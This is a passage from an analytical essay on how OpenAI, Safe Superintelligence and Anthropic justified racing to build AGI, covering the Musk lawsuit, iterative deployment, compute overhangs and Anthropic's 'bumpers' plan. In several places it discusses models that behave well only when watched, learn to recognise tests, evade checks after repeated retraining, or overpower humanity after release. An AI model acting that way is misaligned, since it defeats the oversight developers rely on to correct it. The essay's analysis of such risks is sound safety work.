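On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They warned that Musk could end up with absolute control of AGI, and said he had shown during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to choose a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

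They were less sure what Altman wanted. They asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had avoided thinking seriously about what success would mean because it seemed hubristic, and that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions. These admissions are more convincing than most of what the founders wrote about their own motives because they are unflattering.

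Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. OpenAI remained a non-profit for the time being. Musk decided that OpenAI would certainly fail against Google and that only Tesla had even a small chance of becoming a counterweight. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm the following year.

### How much each fear mattered

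The founders had at least three fears, which support different plans. The fear of a failure that nobody can correct is a reason to slow everyone down or to support one careful project. The fear that one company or person will control AGI is a reason to start a rival. The fear that AGI's owner will be careless could also be a reason to start a rival, or to persuade the owner, regulate them or replace them.

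| Document | A failure nobody can correct | Control by one company or person | A careless owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's essays, early 2015 | Main concern, though he doesn't call failure final | Barely discussed | "Bad guys" in general |
| Altman's proposal, May 2015 | Not mentioned | Perhaps implied by naming Google | Perhaps implied by naming Google |
| Altman's plan, June 2015 | Safety is "a first-class requirement" | Main concern | Not mentioned |
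| Musk on the name, November 2015 | An "existential threat" | Main concern | Not mentioned |
| Sutskever on openness, January 2016 | Main concern, if takeoff is sudden | Everyone should share the benefits | An "unscrupulous" builder |
| Brockman and Sutskever, September 2017 | Not mentioned | Main concern | Not mentioned |
| Musk's testimony, 2026 | AI "could also kill us all" | Google's dominance | Main concern, in the story about Page |

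The fear of concentrated control most influenced the founders' decisions about the lab. In April 2016 Musk wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed, not controlled by any one company or person, and that this was why they had created OpenAI. The fear of an uncorrectable failure is strongest in Altman's essays, while Sutskever treats such a failure as one possible scenario. The fear of carelessness comes up most in testimony, where Musk had an obvious interest in presenting himself as defending humanity from Page.

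Opposing a dictatorship is also a flattering motive. In his June plan, Altman promised a "distributed version of the future", but five people, including him and Musk, would decide what to do when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world. One commenter on the emails suspects that Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors even if Page had been more cautious, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. On that view, they would spend little time considering whether to join an existing project and improve it.

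The emails fit this suspicion fairly well. As an investor in DeepMind, Musk was unusually well placed to influence it. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI, but nobody in the published 2015 emails asks whether DeepMind might be such a project. By January 2018 Brockman held a version of premise 4 with a deadline. He believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, which meant by early 2021.

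### Russell's testimony and the verdict

Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert witness, at $5,000 an hour. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he told the court the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity. So he accepted something like premise 3, though a growing commercial lead is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. He treated this premise as a reason to worry about the race, whereas Altman had treated it as a reason to join.

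OpenAI's lawyers persuaded the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude the most extreme risks from Russell's testimony to the jury, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. On cross-examination, they established that Russell wasn't assessing OpenAI's corporate structure or safety policies. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. She also remarked, while the jury was out of the room, that Musk was building a company in exactly the same field despite the dangers he described.

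On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). California allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

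Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that the jury's finding on timing meant it never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the original mission. Both sides claimed more than the verdict supported. OpenAI's lawyer said it confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He said he would appeal.

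## Step-by-step release and the straight shot: OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's founders wrote little in 2015 about whether a failure of alignment would be final. The company took up the question in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, in Altman's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He hoped that releasing weaker systems first and learning from each would make a single all-or-nothing attempt less likely. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the month before, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with nearly the opposite plan, which was to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. Both plans gave their supporters a reason to build quickly.

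### Learning from weaker systems

Altman argued that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so developers have to keep deploying less powerful versions of the technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In this approach, usually called iterative deployment, a developer releases a system, watches what people do with it and uses the lessons to build the next one. Meanwhile, the public and governments can see what AI does, adapt the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low".

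Step-by-step release could help in two ways. Lessons from weaker systems might make developers more likely to align the first dangerous one, which raises r and q in the entry model. Release might also leave the world better defended, so that a misaligned AI couldn't take over and somebody could still correct it, which raises k. Only the second effect makes it less true that there is one try. The first lets developers practice, which Yudkowsky agrees is possible, but the try remains final.

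About two years after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Misuse had often taken different forms from the ones the company had feared most. But these lessons were about people abusing a product that the company could change or withdraw, which is a different problem from an AI that resists correction.

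In the 2023 statement, OpenAI also promised to act as if the risks were existential. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, such as speeding up an unsafe race, began to outweigh the benefits. Altman didn't say how anyone would know when that had happened.

### How going sooner might mean going slower

Iterative deployment doesn't require haste, since a company could release a weak system and then wait ten years. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an analysis by two people outside OpenAI, quotes the case for speed from Altman's statement. AGI might arrive soon or late, and the takeoff from the first AGI to much stronger systems might be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". On this view, if AGI came soon,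 developers would find it easier to coordinate and the compute overhang would be smaller.

The overhang argument starts from the fact that an AI's abilities depend on both its algorithms and its computing power. If developers always use the biggest computers they can afford, they have to wait for bigger ones before they can build a much stronger AI, and those take time to pay for and build. The ten-year moratorium that Hassabis argued against would remove that wait. If the price of computing halved every two years during the moratorium, the same money would buy 32 times as much computing power by the end. The first developer to start again could then skip five doublings and all the intermediate systems that people might have learned from.

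Something similar could happen with algorithms. Scott Alexander sets out this version of the argument in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) before criticising it. If researchers neglect algorithms now, an AI somewhat smarter than people might discover better ones by itself and become vastly smarter on the hardware it already has. If researchers have already found them, the AI needs more hardware to improve, and somebody will probably notice an order for a billion dollars' worth of computers.

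OpenAI's plan gives up time before takeoff to gain time during it. Suppose a cautious world would have 20 years before takeoff and 1 year during it, while a hurried world would have 10 years before and 3 during. If a year of takeoff is worth w earlier years, the cautious world has the equivalent of 20 + w years and the hurried one 10 + 3w, so hurrying is better if w is more than 5. It could be that high, because during takeoff researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and governments usually regulate things only once they can see them. One commenter on the analysis thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. But if hurrying fails to lengthen the takeoff, the hurried world gets only 10 + w, which is worse for any value of w.

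### What has to be true

The two analysts tried to state the case as Altman would, though neither fully believed it. They divided it into four claims.

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one.
2. It is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during takeoff is worth so much more than time beforehand that the exchange is a good one.
4. People can get through a slow takeoff safely even if it starts soon.

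The first claim is fairly uncontroversial, although a slow takeoff also gives more developers time to build powerful models. Most of the problems are with the second. A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can bring AGI forward, but it can't control what happens next. In his own statement, Altman expected even a transition that began slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", which are the stages the plan is meant to save time for.

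The second claim also depends on coordination. In 2023 the few leading labs were all Western, and most took the danger seriously. The analysts thought this might not last, since commercial incentives could strengthen and new labs could split off from old ones. SSI split off from OpenAI the following year. A company that hurries and succeeds makes stronger incentives and further splits more likely.

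The fourth claim relies on leading developers agreeing to slow down once a test reveals something dangerous, and on AI doing much of the alignment research. The analysts argue that evaluating such research is easier than producing it, so people can use each generation of AI to help align the next. This works only while people can tell good research from bad, and another commenter doubted they could once the AI was cleverer than they were. It also requires a company that wants the help. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence said it never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised.

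One of the commenters compared accelerating with holding back in two scenarios. If alignment is very hard and takeoff is fast regardless, humanity's chance of survival might be 0 per cent if companies accelerate and 1 per cent if they don't. If alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a great deal, accelerating might raise the chance from 5 to 50 per cent. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without it. On these numbers, someone would have to be about 98 per cent sure of being in the first scenario to prefer holding back.

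That result depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration improves the odds tenfold in the second world. The commenter also left out worlds where alignment is difficult but takeoff is slow anyway, in which hurrying only reduces the time to prepare. If acceleration lowers the chance of survival there from 60 to 10 per cent, and all three worlds are equally likely, the overall chance of survival is 22 per cent with holding back and 20 per cent with acceleration. The overhang argument can therefore justify acceleration only for someone who already thinks overhangs are one of the main factors that will determine takeoff speed.

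### Alexander's objection

Alexander complained that OpenAI was using up time that alignment researchers needed. He compared its statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, and drilling until then. He granted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because every ton of carbon does some harm, while a chatbot may do none. But each harmless chatbot can still bring the dangerous systems closer. The year before, forecasters on Metaculus had expected superintelligence in about 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which cut the time researchers had left from twenty years to eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

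He also pointed out that the plan as written would be much slower than what OpenAI was doing. A developer that wanted society to adapt would release one AI, then wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months, although nobody thought society had adjusted to any of them.

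Alexander considered a better argument for speed, based on keeping a lead of the kind Hassabis wanted for his single project. Under this argument, careful developers should go as fast as possible until just before dangerous AI arrives, then use their lead when there are more relevant systems to study. Alexander doubted that the lead was real. Within a few months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. The alignment researchers he had spoken to said existing systems already gave them as much work as they could handle. One of them thought the argument for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

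The plan also requires a lab that has spent years racing to stay ahead to stop and use its lead for safety, just when releasing a lucrative product is most tempting. If it doesn't, everyone has lost the early years and gained nothing in return. This seems to me the most serious of Alexander's doubts, because it concerns whether there is any benefit at all, while the other two concern how large the benefit is.

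### The argument over GPT-2

By March 2025 OpenAI sounded more confident that progress would be gradual. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". OpenAI argued that if AGI arrived suddenly, the only way to prepare would be to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, but if it arrives gradually, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the present one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

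OpenAI's example of the older attitude was GPT-2, a February 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI at first withheld the full model, then released part of it, and all of it some months later. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called this "outsized caution" of the kind that made sense only if AGI would arrive suddenly.

Miles Brundage, who had helped manage the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, said this was wrong. According to Nolan, he wrote that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he called entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He worried about the standard of proof the new account seemed to set, under which anyone with a concern would look alarmist and the company would "just keep shipping" unless there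 was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

OpenAI's stated reason at the time supports him. The Decoder quotes its 2019 worry that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". This concern about human misuse makes sense however gradually AGI arrives.

GPT-2 presented a small version of the one-try problem. Critics wanted anyone to be able to download the full model for free, but a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI look for harm before making a decision it couldn't reverse. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, an essay replying to the 2025 statement, defends the GPT-2 release by arguing that the point of iterative deployment is to find out whether a model is harmless while its maker can still turn it off. Checking was not a mistake just because GPT-2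 turned out to be harmless.

The same essay argues that gradual progress is not necessarily safe, because abilities can improve smoothly while a safety measure stops working all at once. For example, an AI might get steadily better at recognising tests, but the tests would keep giving useful results until it recognised nearly all of them. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and small changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal from their predecessors.

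OpenAI itself conceded some of these points. It wrote that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a future model became too dangerous to release normally, the company might limit it to trusted users, or keep the AI in-house and release only tools that the AI had developed. Its plan would then be much like Sutskever's.

### One goal and one product

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. In a very short founding statement, SSI called itself the first "straight-shot" lab of its kind, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It said it would have no product cycles to distract it and that its business model would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how SSI would earn a return for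 its investors.

This plan comes close to deliberately choosing a single attempt. If a company's first release is a superintelligence, flaws that only public use can reveal will go undiscovered until a superintelligence is released. The plan is open to the objection Karnofsky made to the Singularity Institute in 2012, that its founders were staking everything on an AI nobody had tried out in the world. SSI would presumably build and test weaker systems internally, so it wouldn't be relying on theory alone, but those systems wouldn't be tested by millions of users, hostile hackers or most outside researchers.

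Someone who firmly believes there is only a single try at alignment may think it sensible to skip public releases, since developers can't learn the most important lesson from weaker systems. On this view, releases would add little safety and a lot of competition. Someone who expects most mistakes to be correctable would lose a great deal of useful learning by skipping them.

It is less clear that the founders reasoned this way. In their statement, they call safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time, but they don't mention that a failure might be final. The better evidence is the plan for a sudden takeoff in Sutskever's January 2016 email to Musk.

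SSI also intended its straight shot to be fast, with capabilities advancing "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The safety condition could limit that speed, since a lab that kept to it would have to stop whenever its safety research fell behind. But the lab would need a way to measure which is ahead, and the statement doesn't offer one, so employees can act only on the goal of going "as fast as possible".

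### What Sutskever said in 2025

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned a straight shot. "Maybe," he said. He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where a "rat race" forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change, because superintelligence might take a long time to arrive and because he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

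Patel pressed Sutskever on safety. He said aeroplanes crash less often than they used to, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed the failures and fixed them. He couldn't think of any technology that had become safe mainly because somebody thought hard about it beforehand. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. He also said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", which might affect SSI's plans.

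His reason, unlike OpenAI's, had less to do with finding faults than with showing people what AI can do. He said that even most people who work on AI can't imagine future AI, and that an essay won't help much. Once AI feels powerful, he expected companies to become far more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors to work together, and governments and the public to demand action. Alexander had listed a similar argument for speed, that an early scare could act as a fire alarm. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on how people respond. ChatGPT showed the public what AI could do, but *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* also calls it a "starting gun" for spending on AI.

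Sutskever's idea of superintelligence had also changed what "release" meant. He described to Patel something like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows very little but can learn any job. SSI would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, with some trial and error along the way. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn every job at once and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

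If that's right, the critical try might not come at launch. The system might be harmless on its first day but able to overpower humanity a year later, after its copies had worked throughout the economy. A gradual release would help if somebody were watching for that change and could still withdraw the system when it came. Otherwise, the developer would go through the critical try without noticing, when many people already depended on the AI.

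Parts of the interview sound like a one-shot view. Sutskever said that developers should want their first real superintelligence to be aligned, and that "the whole problem is the power". But he expected several such AIs to appear at roughly the same time, and thought things could go well for quite a while if the first several cared about sentient life. He also wanted some limit on how powerful the strongest could become. He described SSI as an attempt to be "a voice and a participant", and didn't claim that it had to be first. He forecast an AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

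That makes SSI a less aggressive entrant than the founding statement suggests, and a lab without products gives its rivals fewer advances to chase. SSI could still hurry them later. Sutskever said that when one company succeeds with a new approach, others won't know how it was done but will know that "something different is possible", and will try to work it out.

### Money and insulation

By then SSI had raised $3 billion. Sutskever argued that this was more than it seemed compared with other labs' funding, because those labs spend much of their money on serving customers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

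In July 2026, NVIDIA announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA didn't disclose the amount, but Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg figure of $5 billion. Until then, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that SSI had raised a total of $8 billion by October and had earlier been valued at $32 billion, citing *The Economist*.

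Sutskever said SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI had changed its mind about release but had not yet launched a product, and it still guarded its research closely.

SSI may be insulated from customers, but it still faces pressure from investors. Those who value the company at $32 billion expect it to be worth more eventually, and with only one product, SSI can repay them only by finishing it. So far it seems to have withstood the pressure. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused when Meta offered to buy the company, although Gross then left for Meta. The pressure would be harder to resist if SSI had something that looked like superintelligence, needed another two years to check it, and was running out of cash.

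### What would count as evidence

A long run of harmless releases is weaker evidence for OpenAI's approach than it looks. If each release had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, there would still be about a 53 per cent chance of six in a row without one. The danger probably also rises as the models improve.

Successful predictions would be more convincing. Before each release, OpenAI could publish what it had learned from the previous model and how it expected the next one to misbehave. If those predictions stayed accurate across large jumps in ability, that would be a reason to think the lessons will carry over to a system nobody can correct. Repeated surprises would be a reason to doubt that they will, even if each was easy to fix.

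OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and added safeguards before restoring some of it. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, and it does show that using a model can reveal things that tests don't. But the use was internal, and SSI could do the same without releasing anything. To justify public release, OpenAI needs to show that the public finds dangerous faults that employees wouldn't, and that finding them is worth the extra competition.

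OpenAI would also have to show that it can stop. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* argues that iterative deployment is good only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. A pause that loses a company customers or its lead is better evidence of this than one that only delays it by a few days. The overhang argument also needs evidence that moving early made later progress slower or steadier than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited, so this part of the case may never get a clean test.

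The absence of accidents at SSI proves almost nothing, because the public has had nothing to use. SSI would have useful evidence if an alignment method it developed on weak systems then worked, unchanged, on much stronger ones the method hadn't been designed for. Outsiders, including people who wanted the method to fail, would have to be able to check the result. SSI could also say in advance what findings would make it delay a launch, and who besides its founders could insist on the delay. Nvidia got an unusual look at SSI's research before the July deal, but it was deciding whether to invest.

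## Anthropic: staying at the frontier because others will

Former OpenAI staff had already founded a rival before Safe Superintelligence. Around the start of 2021, Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic, which he still runs. He had been OpenAI's vice president of research (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *'Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant'*).

Anthropic's founders explained what they wanted to build more fully than what had gone wrong at OpenAI. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's main early statement of its purpose, doesn't mention the split. It says a major reason the company exists is the need for safety research on the most capable models, which takes "an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety". OpenAI could obviously work with large models, so the founders presumably doubted that it put safety first.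 Outsiders have asked what in particular gave them those doubts.

### Why a safety lab would want large models

The founders had unusually good reasons to expect powerful AI. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which show that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The same team then led the work on GPT-3. By 2023 Anthropic expected the computing power used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The company wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the one it expected.

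This is premise 2 of the argument for building first, that someone will build the AI whatever we do. Here it is a fairly good forecast, but the forecasters had also done a great deal to make it come true. GPT-3, which they had helped build, was one of the strongest demonstrations that larger models were worth paying for.

Anthropic gave several reasons why people who care about safety should build large models themselves rather than only study small ones. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticise another's answers, work only with capable models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it. Renting access to another company's model doesn't help much, since researchers have to retrain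 a model and examine its inner workings.

The company admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. Research on frontier models might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Anthropic later condensed the argument into a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, quotes with some scorn. The company calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about safety. (The commenter replies that a company working with the American military has an odd idea of safety, and that the real danger is a monopoly of the rich and powerful.)

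The passage contains premise 2 again, along with premise 4, that we would be more careful. It doesn't mention a failure that nobody can repair or require anyone to finish first. It refers to "labs" in the plural, and a lab in third place can still be at the frontier.

In the entry model from earlier, a newcomer's safety matters only if it wins, so the model leaves out this kind of benefit. Suppose the newcomer also publishes research that raises every developer's chance of aligning its AI by an amount s. The effect of entry is then (1 − k)[p(q − r) + s − d]. A lab that is no safer than its rivals and never finishes first still does good if s is larger than d. If its research raises the chance of alignment by 0.08 and its presence in the race lowers it by 0.05, the chance of a good outcome rises by 0.03 when failure is final.

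However, s and d probably rise together. The closer a lab is to the frontier, the more useful its research is to the other leading developers, and the more reason they have to hurry. And s is zero if nobody uses the research. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the 2023 statement, asks why other labs would pay attention to what the company publishes. He also complains that it never discusses incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Both points are fair, since the company's case for existing depends on resisting that pressure.

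### Three scenarios

Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard alignment would be. In its 2023 statement, it described three scenarios for the difficulty, with a different role for the company in each.

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient, and there is very little chance that a failure of alignment causes a catastrophe. The main dangers are misuse and disruption, such as job losses or shifts in power between countries. Anthropic would speed up the benefits of AI and perhaps help governments with the disruption. It said the stakes of anything it did would then be much lower.
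- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but people can prevent it with a large scientific and engineering effort. Anthropic would identify the dangers, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to others. It expected its research to matter most here.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would gather as much evidence as it could that safety methods don't work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If the problem were only nearly impossible, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on it.

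Anthropic wrote that methods for finding and fixing safety problems would need "iterative development", and that it wasn't very attached to any particular plan because it expected to learn as it went. Most of this would be useless to a company that believed strictly in a single try. Anthropic's position is close to Christiano's view that people can learn a lot from weaker systems.

The worry about having only one try appears in Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios. The company warned that the worst of them might look just like the optimistic ones until somebody built a very powerful AI. A model that passes even very hard tests may be well aligned, or it may be good enough at deception to behave well whenever it is watched. Anthropic hoped that researchers could eventually use interpretability to distinguish the two. It said that until there was enough evidence, it should act as though it might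 still be in a pessimistic scenario.

In that scenario, winning the race doesn't help, because a careful lab causes the same disaster as a careless one. Being at the frontier helps the lab only by giving it better evidence and a better chance of being heard. Yudkowsky would agree with the recommendation, and differs from Anthropic mainly in thinking that the existing evidence is already sufficient.

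The plan's weakness is that the company didn't say how much evidence it would need to sound the alarm or to stop. It promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels only if it could meet safety standards, but it has since dropped its pledge to pause on its own. Anthropic would also be warning about a product it sells. Some people who favour faster development already suspect that the industry's warnings are meant to win regulations that suit the largest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

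### Catching misalignment and trying again

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes in more detail how the company might get through an intermediate scenario. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The essay suggests that developers who can't reliably align an AI on the first attempt may still be able to notice when they have failed and fix it.

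A developer trains a model as well as it can, then examines the model's behaviour and internal workings in several largely independent ways. If a warning sign appears, staff look for the cause, go back to a point in training before the fault arose and try again. They release the model only when the warning signs have gone, and keep monitoring it afterwards. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan and explain as well as they can why alignment looks so hard.

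This allows many attempts instead of one, provided that failed models can't do irreparable harm before somebody catches them. In the entry model, testing before release raises q, the company's chance of releasing an aligned AI, and monitoring after release raises k, the chance of repairing a failure.

The plan depends on misalignment being detectable. Anthropic reported seeing essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. That is encouraging, but a developer may not learn about a fault that no test can catch until the model does harm.

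The checks also have to fail independently, so that if one misses a dangerous model, another is likely to catch it. Anthropic thought half a dozen good checks would be enough for early AGI. If each missed a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time, and the misses were unrelated, all six would miss it less than once in a thousand. But if one dangerous model in ten could fool all of them, adding more checks of the same kind would never get the miss rate below 10 per cent.

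Retraining a model until the warnings stop may select for one that is good at avoiding warnings. Anthropic thought excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds of retraining, while two or three checks might fail within a handful. It added that the danger depends on how common misalignment was to begin with. Suppose the checks miss 5 per cent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, about 5 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, about half of those that pass are misaligned, even though the checks are just as good. A long series of failed attempts is therefore a reason to distrust the model that eventually passes.

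Even if this approach worked at first, Anthropic expected it to start failing once AI became substantially better than people at reasoning, because such a system might evade checks in ways no human tester had imagined. The company hoped that early AGI systems would be doing much of the safety research by then. So the plan only postpones the first critical try until developers have better help, and it relies on that help being trustworthy.

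Finally, the developer must have time. Each new attempt may mean throwing away part of an expensive training run, and Anthropic acknowledged that rivals and regulators would have to give developers as long as the work took. It also wrote that investigating more risks, and in more depth, is prudent if a developer has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. This candidly describes how d works inside a company. The plan gives a lab a way to recover from its mistakes, but how thoroughly the lab looks for them depends partly on how careless it thinks its competitors are.

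### From a withheld Claude to the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, at least six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

This is good evidence that the founders' reluctance was sincere, because an early release might have made Anthropic the company that introduced the public to chatbots. But a rule of waiting until others have something comparable slows the field only if all the leading labs follow it. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the rule gave Anthropic little reason to keep waiting.

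In 2023 the company also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. Critics say its leaders went further in private. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that they repeatedly gave investors, staff and others the impression that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. The company then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly admitting a change of policy.

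Outsiders can't easily check what somebody implied to an investor. The written statements are weaker than a promise never to lead, and they leave room for judgment. Still, a company that withholds its research to avoid speeding up progress should explain itself when it releases a model that shows competitors what is possible.

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was plainly a willing participant in the race. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also says that Anthropic remarked "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed the White House accord in September.

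Amodei replied with his own list, including delaying the release of the Mythos model, filtering dangerous biology very aggressively, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and supporting controls on chip exports. thezvi accepts that these required substantial sacrifices. He concludes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks its methods can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't.

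If Calvin quotes it fairly, the remark about second place goes well beyond the 2023 argument. A lab has to be near the front to do safety research on frontier models, but a lab one or two months behind the leader can do nearly all the experiments that Anthropic listed. A lab has to be first only if it means to use its lead, for example to set the standards that others follow, or to slow down near the end without being overtaken, as Hassabis hoped to.

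CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the company's behaviour points to the second of these aims. On this critic's reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can still control. It would then use its lead for alignment research, let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a pivotal act. This would resemble MIRI's plan of the mid-2010s, with far more money and far less secrecy. But CA23 infers this plan from Anthropic's conduct, and a company that only wanted to sell the best models would behave much the same until the last stage.

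CA23 also expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave very little time to retrain a model several times and study each failure. In Anthropic's favour, the same critic says that commercial success is useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the first stage of training models, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In posts quoted by Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they were locked in a race because "they believe no one else will act responsibly,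 so they must do it themselves".

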